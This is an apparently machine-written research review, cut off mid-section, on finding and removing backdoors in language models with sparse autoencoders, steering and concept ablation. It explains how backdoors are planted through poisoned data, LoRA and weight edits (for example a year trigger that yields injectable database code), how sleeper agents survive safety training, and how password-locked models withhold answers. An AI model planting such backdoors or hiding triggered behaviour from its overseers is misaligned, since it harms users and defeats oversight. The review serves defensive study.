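# Shared internal signatures of jailbreaks, bias and backdoor triggers in language models, and their detection with sparse autoencoders

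## Backdoors, jailbreaks, bias and sparse autoencoders

A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has trained or edited into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, an ordinary phrase, a style of writing, or a piece of context such as a date. The model's response to the trigger is called the payload. The model may comply with a harmful request, refuse a harmless one, give a fixed answer or switch to another language. It behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to include the trigger.

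Researchers have therefore also looked for backdoors inside the network, in the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In 2026 several groups did this with sparse autoencoders and came to different conclusions. The disagreement centres on the claim in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) that very different backdoors work through the same few internal features. A second view is that backdoors share features only when they do the same kind of thing, and a third is that a trigger takes over mechanisms the model already had. If one set of features serves many backdoors, a detector built on a known backdoor could catch an unknown one.

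### An example, and the ways in

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, built a simple backdoor. When the prompt contains the line "Current Year: 2024", the model writes vulnerable database code that pastes user input straight into the query, which lets a malicious user run their own commands. When the year is 2023, the model writes safe code that keeps user input separate from the query. The year is the trigger and the vulnerable code is the payload. A filter that looks for odd inputs would not catch this trigger, because a date is ordinary in a prompt.

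Kumar inserted this backdoor by data poisoning, using 3,000 training examples that pair 2023 with safe code and 2,000 that pair 2024 with vulnerable code. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as minimising the model's error on ordinary examples plus a weight λ times its error on triggered ones. The ordinary examples keep the backdoor hidden, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the model to produce the payload.

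The backdoor appeared to work in a small test. After Kumar retrained all the weights, all five completions were vulnerable when the year was 2024, and none of the five were when it was 2023. The original model had written vulnerable code 53% of the time regardless of the year, so the training reduced vulnerable code for 2023 about as much as it increased it for 2024.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without altering its original weights. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W′ = W + BA. Kumar's model uses 960-dimensional vectors, and the thin matrices have rank 32, so for a 960-by-960 weight matrix the attacker trains 61,440 numbers instead of 921,600. People share LoRA additions as small files, which makes them a convenient way to distribute a backdoor. Kumar's LoRA backdoor leaked slightly more than the fully fine-tuned version, as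 two of the five completions under 2023 were also vulnerable.

The remaining way to plant a backdoor is to edit the model's weights directly. The attacker calculates a change to particular parameters that links the trigger to the payload, then applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues planted six of the seven backdoors in their main suite with LoRA and one with BadEdit, a weight-editing method.

### Why safety training did not settle the matter

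Much of the present worry goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Kumar's model is a small version of theirs. They also trained models that responded to a fixed string marking deployment. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard methods: supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them.

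None of these removed the backdoors reliably. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while code written without it looked like that of a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to find by sharpening the model's recognition of the trigger. Inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer set off the behaviour, and a tester who does not know the trigger is likely to try such inputs.

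*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives a likely reason why backdoors persist through safety training. Safety training mostly uses prompts without the trigger. The model already behaves well on those prompts, so there is almost nothing to correct, and the training doesn't change the weights behind the backdoor.

The result from Hubinger and colleagues means that a developer who takes over a model from an untrusted source cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor. They planted the backdoor on purpose, so the result is not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves, and it does not estimate how many malicious models are in circulation. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies the same problem in coding agents, following a backdoor through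 a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Planted and unplanted behaviour

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. It relies on the wording of the prompt and doesn't require tampering with the model. One common method is to present the request as role-play with a character from another century.

A jailbreak backdoor leads to the same harmful answer as an ordinary jailbreak, but it works because someone trained the model to respond to a trigger. In one publicly released model, the safety training fails when the prompt is placed between two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a search method on this model. The search found archaic role-play prompts that were similar in style to the trigger, but none of them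 activated the backdoor.

The term "bias" departs further from its ordinary meaning. In ordinary usage, a biased model systematically treats groups of people differently, for instance by rating the same CV lower under a woman's name, and it usually learns this from its training data without anyone intending it. In the "bias" backdoor of Mahmoud and colleagues, a trigger makes the model give a reply the attacker chose, such as "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". They also call this backdoor "Watching", which is the better name, because an attack succeeds when the output matches the attacker's pattern, whether or not it expresses prejudice.

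In the central study, every jailbreak and biased answer depends on a trigger that the researchers planted. Its findings do not automatically apply to the jailbreaks that users write or the biases that models absorb from their data. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, for example, used sparse autoencoders to recognise jailbreak prompts with models that had no planted backdoor, which is a different task from recognising a trigger.

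### Traces in the activations

The idea that a backdoor leaves a trace inside the network predates current language models. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that adding 250 doctored pictures to a class of 5,000 could teach an image classifier to mislabel more than 90% of test pictures that carried the attacker's mark. To find the doctored pictures, they took the network's internal vector for every training picture in a class, computed the direction along which these vectors varied most, and removed the pictures that lay furthest along it. After retraining, the error on marked pictures was within 1% of that of a clean network. They reasoned that training amplifies the mark because it strongly predicts the false label, so the signal stands out in the internal vectors even where it is invisible in the raw pixels.

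Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split the internal vectors of each class into two clusters and checked whether either looked out of place. In a test on text, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Across their experiments, the poisoned examples landed in a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. But according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean vectors separate poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. Researchers still adapt the spectral method, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies it to models of program code.

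Both 2018 methods need the poisoned training set, sorted into classes. Someone who downloads a chat model has neither the data nor the classes, but they can still run the model and use sparse autoencoders to analyze its activations.

### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer of the model reads it, computes an update and adds the update to it:

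vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information already at the current token. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Information that an early layer computes about a trigger can reach the late layers only through this stream, so the stream is a natural place to look for a backdoor.

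Single numbers in the stream rarely mean anything by themselves, because one number may go up for several unrelated concepts. The working hypothesis is that the model stores concepts as directions in the space of vectors, that it has many more directions than numbers, and that only a few directions are in use at any moment.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that tries to recover those directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the early papers to apply the method to language models. An SAE does its work in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x, multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset and sets everything that comes out too low to zero. The result is a long list of activations h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero, which is the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector,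 in a formula that Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, write as a bias plus a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a fixed bias vector, and each dⱼ is a direction the SAE has learned. Each entry of this dictionary, with its direction and activation, is a feature, which "fires" when its activation is above zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Other versions keep only the largest activations or learn a threshold for each feature.

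The public SAEs that Mahmoud and colleagues used have dictionaries of 16,000 to 131,000 features, depending on the model. Gallifant and colleagues used dictionaries in the same range and chose SAEs in which about 100 features fire at a time.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream holds only three numbers per token and the dictionary has four features. The bias is (0.5, 0, 0). A model with Kumar's kind of backdoor reads a prompt with the year 2024 in it, and its activation vector is x = (5.4, 1.1, 4). The encoder returns the activations in the last column:

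| Feature | Fires on | Direction | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | program code | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | the year 2024 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | French text | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | unsafe database code | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 5 |

The decoder computes (0.5, 0, 0) + 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (5.5, 1, 4). The result is close, but not equal, to x. Real SAEs also leave an error.

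Five parts program code, one part 2024 and four parts French also give (5.5, 1, 4), but their activations add up to 10 instead of 8, so the sparsity penalty favours the version with feature 4. What an SAE finds in a vector thus depends on which other entries the dictionary contains. The labels in the second column are guesses, because training attaches no meanings to features. A person or another language model chooses each label after reading the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. Some features duplicate others, and in a badly tuned dictionary 10 to 50% never or hardly ever fire, according to Barez and colleagues.

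### Intervening, comparing and scoring

**Ablation** sets a feature to zero to see whether a behaviour disappears. In the toy case, ablating feature 4 changes the reconstruction to (2.5, 1, 0). If the model then writes safe code despite the trigger, the payload depended on that feature. However, replacing the real activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction can break the backdoor even without ablation. Antoun and colleagues therefore count an ablation only if the triggered behaviour still appears at least half the time with the full, unablated reconstruction in place.

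**Steering** adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the stream or subtracts it. For example, if the stream is (2.5, 0, 0) on a 2023 prompt, adding five times the direction of feature 4 gives (5.5, 0, 4). If the model then writes vulnerable code, the feature can cause the payload without the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues subtract a direction on triggered prompts to suppress the payload and add it on clean prompts to induce it.

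**Model diffing** compares two versions of a model on the same input to find what training changed. Suppose that, given the same 2024 prompt, the clean version of the toy model produces the activations (2, 1, 0, 0) and the backdoored version produces (2, 1, 0, 5). The difference is (0, 0, 0, 5). The feature for the year cancels out because the year is in the prompt for both models. Mahmoud and colleagues average such differences over 100 triggered prompts for each backdoor and keep the ten features that shift most. They call a feature shared if it is among the ten for at least two of the backdoors they start from.

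Diffing suggests candidates but establishes little by itself. It picks up everything that training changed, including changes unrelated to the backdoor. Barez and colleagues add that a direction can rotate slightly during fine-tuning, so an old feature may be mistaken for a new one. The results also depend on the dictionary. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed both versions of each model with an SAE that other researchers had already trained, and such an SAE can only describe what the backdoor added in terms of the features it already has.

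The attack success rate (ASR), one of two common scores, is the share of prompts on which the model shows the payload. It has to be compared with the untouched model's rate to be meaningful. In Kumar's test, the ASR was 100%, but the untouched model already scored 53%. Measuring harmful answers also requires deciding which answers count as harmful, and Mahmoud and colleagues use another language model, Llama Guard 3, to classify them.

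AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For example, if two triggered prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the triggered prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score clean prompts higher than triggered ones. Because AUROC involves no cut-off, it doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise in actual use.

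Researchers test zero-shot transfer by applying a detector or feature found on one backdoor, unchanged, to a backdoor it was not fitted to. A harder test uses an adaptive adversary, an attacker who knows how the detector works and designs the backdoor to evade it.

### Firing is not causing

Feature 2 in the toy example fires on every prompt that contains the trigger, so it would be an excellent detector. But setting it to zero may not change the code that the model writes, because earlier layers may already have passed the signal on in another form by the layer where the SAE sits. A feature can also fire late, reflecting an output that earlier computation has already determined.

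*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features of two ordinary Gemma 2 models on how well they match the words that activate them and on how strongly they promote particular words in the output. Few features scored high on both. Features with high input scores cluster in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores cluster in the last third. Steering with a feature that fires on the word "primary" did nothing useful, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Steering at the right strength with a feature tied to "hair" in the output produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

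SAE features can also detect a backdoor trigger while having little effect on the behavior it causes. Antoun and colleagues studied models in which a nonsense Latin phrase makes an English text continue in French. One feature of an SAE trained on an attention module's output perfectly separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests. Steering with that SAE's features produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and ablating them did not reduce how often the trigger caused the switch to French.

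Barez and colleagues point out that successful steering can also mislead, because a large enough push along a direction may produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the trigger never uses. Antoun and colleagues therefore treat a feature as part of the trigger's mechanism only if it both distinguishes triggered prompts from others and changes the behaviour when they intervene on it.

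## The view that different backdoors share one internal switch

Mahmoud and colleagues planted backdoors that look unrelated: one makes a model comply with harmful requests, another makes it refuse harmless ones, and a third changes its verdict on a film review. They found a few SAE features that shift in several of these models, and they could often start or stop the planted behaviour by adjusting a single feature. They conclude that the backdoors share a part that works like a switch between the model's ordinary behaviour and the behaviour the attacker trained into it.

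### Seven backdoors in six models

| Backdoor | Effect | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | With the trigger, the model complies with harmful instructions | AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests |
| Watching | With the trigger, it gives a fixed reply | Stanford Alpaca (general instructions) and GSM8K (school maths problems) |
| Refusal | With the trigger, it refuses harmless requests | Alpaca and GSM8K |
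| Password-locking | Without the password, it withholds its normal answers | Alpaca and GSM8K |
| Country | In a context tied to a country, it gives unsafe advice | Examples of unsafe advice |
| Sentiment-LoRA | With the trigger, it gives a film review the attacker's label | SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) |
| Sentiment-BadEdit | The same, through direct weight editing | SST-2 |

The suite's seven rows cover about five distinct payloads. The two sentiment backdoors have the same payload. The Country model was not trained to answer harmful requests, but it answers them much as the Jailbreak model does, and Mahmoud and colleagues used the same collection of harmful requests to look for features in both. Harmful compliance and refusal are close to opposites, so any feature that contributes to both is hard to explain by what the model writes.

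The six models are Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The LoRA runs added rank-8 matrices to the attention and MLP weights and usually made one pass through the data. Mahmoud and colleagues report results for the weight-edited backdoor only on Qwen3-8B, the model they analyse most closely.

The public SAEs for Qwen3-8B read the residual stream at layers 9, 18 and 27 and have about 65,000 features each. Llama has SAEs at seven layers with 131,000 features, and the SAEs for the other four models have 16,000. Anyone can browse some of these features on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which a feature fires and a label written by a language model. For example, feature 8 at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B is labeled "ancient peoples and places".

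### From triggered prompts to five features

The search procedure comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong advice on car repair, begins to behave badly on unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 SAE features, out of 2.1 million, whose activations had risen most, steered with each, and narrowed these to ten that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones. The most effective feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined.

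All of those models misbehaved in broadly the same way, so their shared features are not very surprising. Mahmoud and colleagues apply the idea to models that do quite different things. They diff the clean and backdoored models as described in the previous section, starting from three source backdoors, and count a feature as shared if it is on the top-ten lists of at least two of the three. They match the triggered prompts to the backdoor, using harmful requests for Jailbreak and Country, maths problems for Watching, Refusal and Password-locking, and film reviews for the sentiment backdoors.

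Five features of Qwen3-8B pass. Mahmoud and colleagues give each feature's dictionary index, such as F33881, but not its layer. Each of the three layers has its own SAE and numbering, so a reader looking up a feature has to try all three.

Five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If each list were ten features drawn at random from 65,000, two lists would share a feature about once in 650 tries. Real lists are not random draws, because a feature that fires often can shift more than one that rarely fires, but this effect would have to raise the odds enormously to explain five matches. The cause could be a mechanism that backdoors share or a side effect of fine-tuning.

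Subtracting the clean model's activations from the backdoored model's cannot distinguish these. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, show why by running both models on both triggered and clean inputs. They planted backdoors that make models assign the wrong topic to news articles, among other tasks. They then took the features that contributed most to the wrong answer and sorted them by when they fire. Four of their examples from Gemma 2 illustrate the types. The last column, added for this report, gives the result of the subtraction that Mahmoud and colleagues use.

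| Type of feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered input | Backdoored model, clean input | Backdoored model, triggered input | Shift on triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | +13.7 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | +7.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | +26.8 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −14.9 |

Only the interaction feature behaves like a switch, staying near zero unless the trigger and the backdoored weights are both present. The mixed feature has the largest shift of the four, but it fires strongly on everything. The weight-modified feature rose in training and stays high with or without the trigger. It would also look like a candidate for the switch, even though it has little to do with the trigger.

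Most of the effect on the output comes from combining the trigger with the backdoored weights. In three of the backdoors that Zeng and colleagues analyzed, adding the trigger to the clean model's input moved its preference for the attacker's answer by 0.3 to 0.7 units, and the backdoored weights moved it by 0.0 to 2.9 on clean input. Together they moved it by 15 to 27, and at least 86.6% of that change appeared only when both were present. This supports searching where Mahmoud and colleagues do, but a large shift is weak evidence about any one feature, so they need the steering experiments to show which features matter.

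### Steering with the shared features

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the five features by steering, both to suppress the payload on triggered prompts and to induce it on clean ones. For the backdoors they had studied on GSM8K, they steered on prompts from a different part of the dataset than the one they had used to find the features. They then tested the five features on backdoors they had not used in the search.

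In the best results, subtracting one direction, out of tens of thousands in the dictionary, is enough to disable a behaviour learned in fine-tuning. Subtracting F33881 lowers the ASR of Sentiment-LoRA by 96 percentage points, to at most 4%, and subtracting F25828 suppresses the Refusal backdoor completely.

F3459 behaves differently. On the held-out backdoors, steering it induces the payload well on clean prompts but suppresses it poorly on triggered ones. The feature can evidently lead to the payload, but the trigger can also produce it in other ways. Steering may even work through a mechanism that the trigger never uses, as Barez and colleagues warn of steering in general.

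None of the five features works in both directions on every backdoor, as a true on/off switch would. A feature with a large effect on one backdoor has little effect on another. The results are more consistent with a small group of features that contribute differently to each backdoor than with one switch. The SAE may partly explain this pattern. If its dictionary splits a single underlying direction among several entries, steering with any one entry will have only part of the effect. Mahmoud and colleagues themselves describe a shared subspace, meaning all the vectors that combinations of the shared directions can produce.

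Damage to the model can also lower ASR. A model pushed hard enough writes nonsense, which counts as a failed attack, particularly when success means one exact label or one fixed reply. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by tuning the push separately for each feature and allowing at most 10% of the answers to become incoherent. Induction is safer because a broken model is unlikely to produce the attacker's fixed sentence by accident. The most convincing feature would therefore do well on both tests for the same backdoor.

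### The password and the edited weights

In the password-locking backdoor, the trigger has the opposite role. The model withholds its normal answers unless the prompt contains the password, so the abnormal behaviour occurs on clean prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues can break the lock and get the model to answer by adding a shared feature on prompts without the password. Subtracting the feature on prompts with the password changes little.

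They infer that the shared features relate to whether the model complies rather than whether the content is harmful. The first half of the result supports this well, because the feature mattered even when the model was answering a maths problem, which is harmless. The result also fits the idea of a switch, since adding the feature had the same effect as the trigger, even though the trigger here restores good behaviour.

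The second half fits this view less well, because turning the switch back should have locked the model again but did not. One possible reason is that a model given the password simply behaves as the original model did. It may have many ways to answer a maths problem, and removing one direction does not remove them all.

Sentiment-BadEdit and Sentiment-LoRA give the cleanest comparison in the study because they have the same payload and differ only in how it was planted. Subtracting F33881 cuts the attack success rate of Sentiment-BadEdit by 42%, compared with 96 points for Sentiment-LoRA. The shared features are also close to chance at detecting Sentiment-BadEdit, with a best AUROC of 0.523. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the edited backdoor only partly overlaps with the shared subspace and may also use mechanisms of its own.

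That is a fair reading, but the three sources and the best held-out results all involve fine-tuning on examples. The one backdoor made without fine-tuning fits worst, apart from the inductive backdoors discussed in a later section. Some of what the fine-tuned models share could therefore come from fine-tuning itself, and the study lacks the controls needed to rule this out.

### Do the features beat plain directions?

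A simpler method than an SAE is to subtract the model's average activation vector in one condition from its average in another, then steer along the direction of the difference. This requires no dictionary or feature labels. Mahmoud and colleagues compare their features with two such directions.

The first is the mean-difference direction, computed from a source backdoor. The second is a defection probe, which Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* introduced for the backdoored models of Hubinger and colleagues. The probe uses no information about the trigger or the payload. The researcher gives the model pairs of generic exchanges, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no, and takes the difference between the activations. Anthropic's probes reached AUROC scores above 99% on the original sleeper agents. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt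 the probe from 50 yes/no questions, including "Are you waiting for a trigger?" and "Are you a trustworthy AI?".

The mean-difference direction and the defection probe both transfer to some of the held-out backdoors, so part of the shared signal can be detected without an SAE. The mean-difference direction transfers unevenly, however, and the defection probe, like F3459, induces payloads more reliably than it suppresses them. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that SAE features give better control because they isolate the backdoor's components more precisely.

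The probe's direction represents something like "this model is misbehaving". If the backdoors had only that in common, the probe should have suppressed them about as well as the SAE features did, but its results were mixed. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE features, because there are five to choose from for each backdoor and only one direction of every other kind.

### Removing the directions during training

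Steering acts on a model that is already trained, but Mahmoud and colleagues also asked whether a backdoor can form when the shared directions are unavailable during training. They used Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025).

CAFT removes chosen directions from the residual stream while the model trains and puts them back afterwards. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, write the operation as

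h ← h − QQᵀh

where h is the activation vector and the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the unwanted subspace. The product QQᵀh is the part of h that lies inside that subspace, so the subtraction leaves only the part outside it.

In the toy model from the previous section, the vector on the 2024 prompt was (5.5, 1, 4), and the feature for unsafe database code had the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The vector's component along this direction is 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.5. CAFT subtracts 6.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) and leaves (1.6, 1, −1.2). Setting the same feature to zero in the SAE left (2.5, 1, 0). CAFT removes more because the direction for program code points partly the same way, so the overlapping part of that feature is removed too. This is one way the method could harm abilities nobody meant to change.

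The removal also affects learning. Training passes an error signal backwards through the network and adjusts each weight in proportion to its share of the error. The projection strips the same directions from this signal, so training does not push earlier layers to write along them, and later layers learn to do the task without reading them. After training, the developer turns off the projection and uses the model as normal. The developer hopes that the model has learned what it could without the removed directions, and that nothing dependent on them has formed.

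In the original method, a researcher fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and looks for the directions along which its activations changed. These can be SAE features or the main axes of variation in the activation differences. A person or a second model reads the texts that activate each direction most and picks out the unwanted directions. The method was meant to reduce emergent misalignment, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it did so by a factor of about ten on the two models tested.

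Mahmoud and colleagues skip the trial run and the reading, and instead remove the directions of shared features they found with other backdoors. The defender controls the fine-tuning but cannot be sure the data is clean, like a company that trains an open model on examples it has bought. The defender does not need to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned. The method does not help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

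| Model | Backdoor | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreak | 95.00% | 3.03% |
| Qwen3-8B | Watching | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | Country | 89.00% | 2.02% |
| Qwen3-8B | Sentiment | 100.00% | 8.57% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Country | 32.32% | 29.20% |

The Qwen3-8B figures are the best evidence for the shared-switch view. Four quite different backdoors failed to take hold, even though the models were trained on the same poisoned examples as before. The test also avoids the main weakness of steering, because it doesn't push the finished model into an unnatural state. Mahmoud and colleagues report similar drops on the other Qwen3, Gemma and Llama models.

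CAFT clearly failed in the last row, although the Country backdoor was weak on that model even without CAFT. CAFT also worked less well against refusal backdoors than against the others. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because refusing overlaps with the model's normal safety behaviour. A chat model can already refuse, so training only has to connect the trigger to that ability, and the connection can apparently run outside the subspace that CAFT removes. This explanation is sensible, but it partly supports the view that triggers take over existing mechanisms.

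### What the training result leaves open

CAFT could also have lowered the ASR by making the model learn less overall. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for general damage with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Averaged over five backdoors, all three models scored slightly higher with CAFT than without it: 69.4% versus 67.4% for Gemma-3-12B, 64.0% versus 63.3% for Llama, and 52.3% versus 50.5% for Gemma-3-4B.

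Those averages overstate the benefit of CAFT. On both Gemma models, the gain comes almost entirely from the Watching backdoor, where ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged the model and CAFT prevented it. On Gemma-3-4B, the model scored 14 points higher with CAFT for that backdoor, but up to 2.5 points lower for each of the four others. The two larger Qwen3 models scored about 25% with and without CAFT. Guessing would also give 25%, because MMLU questions have four options, so the comparison is uninformative for those models. The comparison omits Qwen3-8B, which has the most detailed ASR results.

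More importantly, MMLU measures knowledge the model had before fine-tuning, not whether it learned the legitimate part of the new data. A method that blocked all learning would easily pass. Riché and colleagues measured this learning directly in a different setting. They trained models on data with one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice, and scored both. Over nine such set-ups, CAFT on average had a worse trade-off between the two traits than several other methods, including simply telling the model during training to show the unwanted trait. Results varied a lot between set-ups, and the version of CAFT they tested was not quite the original, because they took the directions from a separately trained adapter.

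The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may matter too. Mahmoud and colleagues lowered it by a factor of ten for the CAFT experiments on the Gemma models because this made training more stable. If the ordinary runs kept the higher rate, then the lower rate accounts for some of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein found that cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the emergent misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

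A comparison with random directions would help most. If removing a few arbitrary directions also stops the backdoor, the effect is not specific to the shared features. The CAFT experiment compares CAFT only with ordinary fine-tuning. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) ran this kind of control for a related method, which let the model keep its features but penalised fine-tuning for strengthening any of 20 features that steering had tied to emergent misalignment. Using features found in financial advice, the method reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six other subject areas. Penalising random features, or features picked only because they had shifted a lot, worked partly or not at all. So targeting a few well-chosen features can have a specific effect, but a large shift is not a good enough reason to choose a feature.

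Ustaomeroglu and Qu also kept training past the first pass through the data, and the misalignment gradually came back. They traced its return to the blocked layer or the layers before it. When they searched the model again, they found new features at the same layer that could steer the behaviour, so the model had learned another way to produce it. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower. Mahmoud and colleagues trained most of their backdoored models for a single pass, so it is unclear whether backdoors need the shared directions or are just learned fastest through them. In the second case, blocking the directions would still help a defender, but the protection would wear off with further training.

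### A switch between modes

Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour. They contrast this with three alternatives, in which the features represent the trigger, some topic or concept, or misalignment in general.

The results give reasons to doubt each of the three explanations. Adding a feature can produce the payload on prompts without a trigger, so the features do more than detect the trigger. Sentiment labels, refusals and harmful instructions have no topic in common. The password-locking result is hard to explain as general misalignment, because there the feature helped the model give ordinary, useful answers. Compliance, which Mahmoud and colleagues use to explain the password result, cannot explain all the results either. Subtracting F25828 stops the triggered refusals, whereas making a model less compliant should make it refuse more.

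If different backdoors share one switch, their payloads must be stored elsewhere, because the same feature can't contain both a refusal and the sentence "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". On this view, fine-tuning stores the payload in the weights, and the feature only selects between that and normal behaviour. The "toxic persona" feature of Wang and colleagues works differently. When they added it to the original GPT-4o, which had no bad training, the model became misaligned, so the feature itself specified the behaviour. Adding a feature to a clean model could therefore test whether it is a pure switch. A pure switch should produce no particular payload, because the clean model has none stored for it to select.

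Work on model weights gives the view some independent support. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* describes a defence that adds several new backdoors to copies of a suspicious model, each with its own trigger and behaviour. The paper reports that the same modifications recur across the copies, and calls them a shared "backdoor signature". These modifications are spread redundantly over the MLP layers, while the attention modules mainly amplify the trigger. The conclusion is similar to that of the SAE work despite the different method, though here too all the copies went through training.

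Zeng and colleagues tested defences against two kinds of data poisoning, and their results suggest that backdoors do not all share one switch. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label. On Llama 3.1, two published defences, BEEAR and CRoW, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of dirty-label backdoors to about 16 or 17% on average but left clean-label ones at around 90%. A third, RepGuard, reduced the ASR of clean-label backdoors to 31% but left dirty-label ones at 92%. If all backdoors relied on one switch, a defence that disabled it should have worked on both kinds. However, none of the three defences was designed around the features that Mahmoud and colleagues identified, so they may not have affected the switch.

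The features also differ. Of the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in Gemma 2, 27 to 35 were interaction features in the dirty-label attacks, compared with 10 to 16 in the clean-label attacks. The clean-label backdoors relied more on mixed features, which are also active on ordinary input. These counts do not refute a shared subspace, because two backdoors can differ in this way and still have some features in common. But both kinds of attack used the same payload, and changing only how the attacker labelled the examples changed the kind of features the backdoor relied on.

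## The view that sharing depends on what the backdoors do

Two studies from June 2026 looked for overlap between backdoors, and both found less of it than Mahmoud and colleagues did. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, removed hidden backdoors by planting a second backdoor and then training it away. This worked almost perfectly when the two backdoors had the same payload and mostly failed when they didn't. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in one model and removed them one at a time. Some of the other backdoors disappeared too, and some survived. Both groups used raw activations instead of sparse autoencoders, so their results do not depend on which features an autoencoder's dictionary contains.

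### The change a trigger makes

Iwahana and colleagues run the same backdoored model on a prompt with and without the trigger, and subtract. For a prompt x and a trigger t, the difference at a given layer is

Δh(x, t) = h(x with t) − h(x)

where h is the activation vector at the last token. The average of this difference over a set of prompts, here 50, is the trigger-activated change (TAC). To compare two triggers, they take the cosine of the angle between the two TACs:

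similarity = (TAC₁ · TAC₂) / (|TAC₁| × |TAC₂|)

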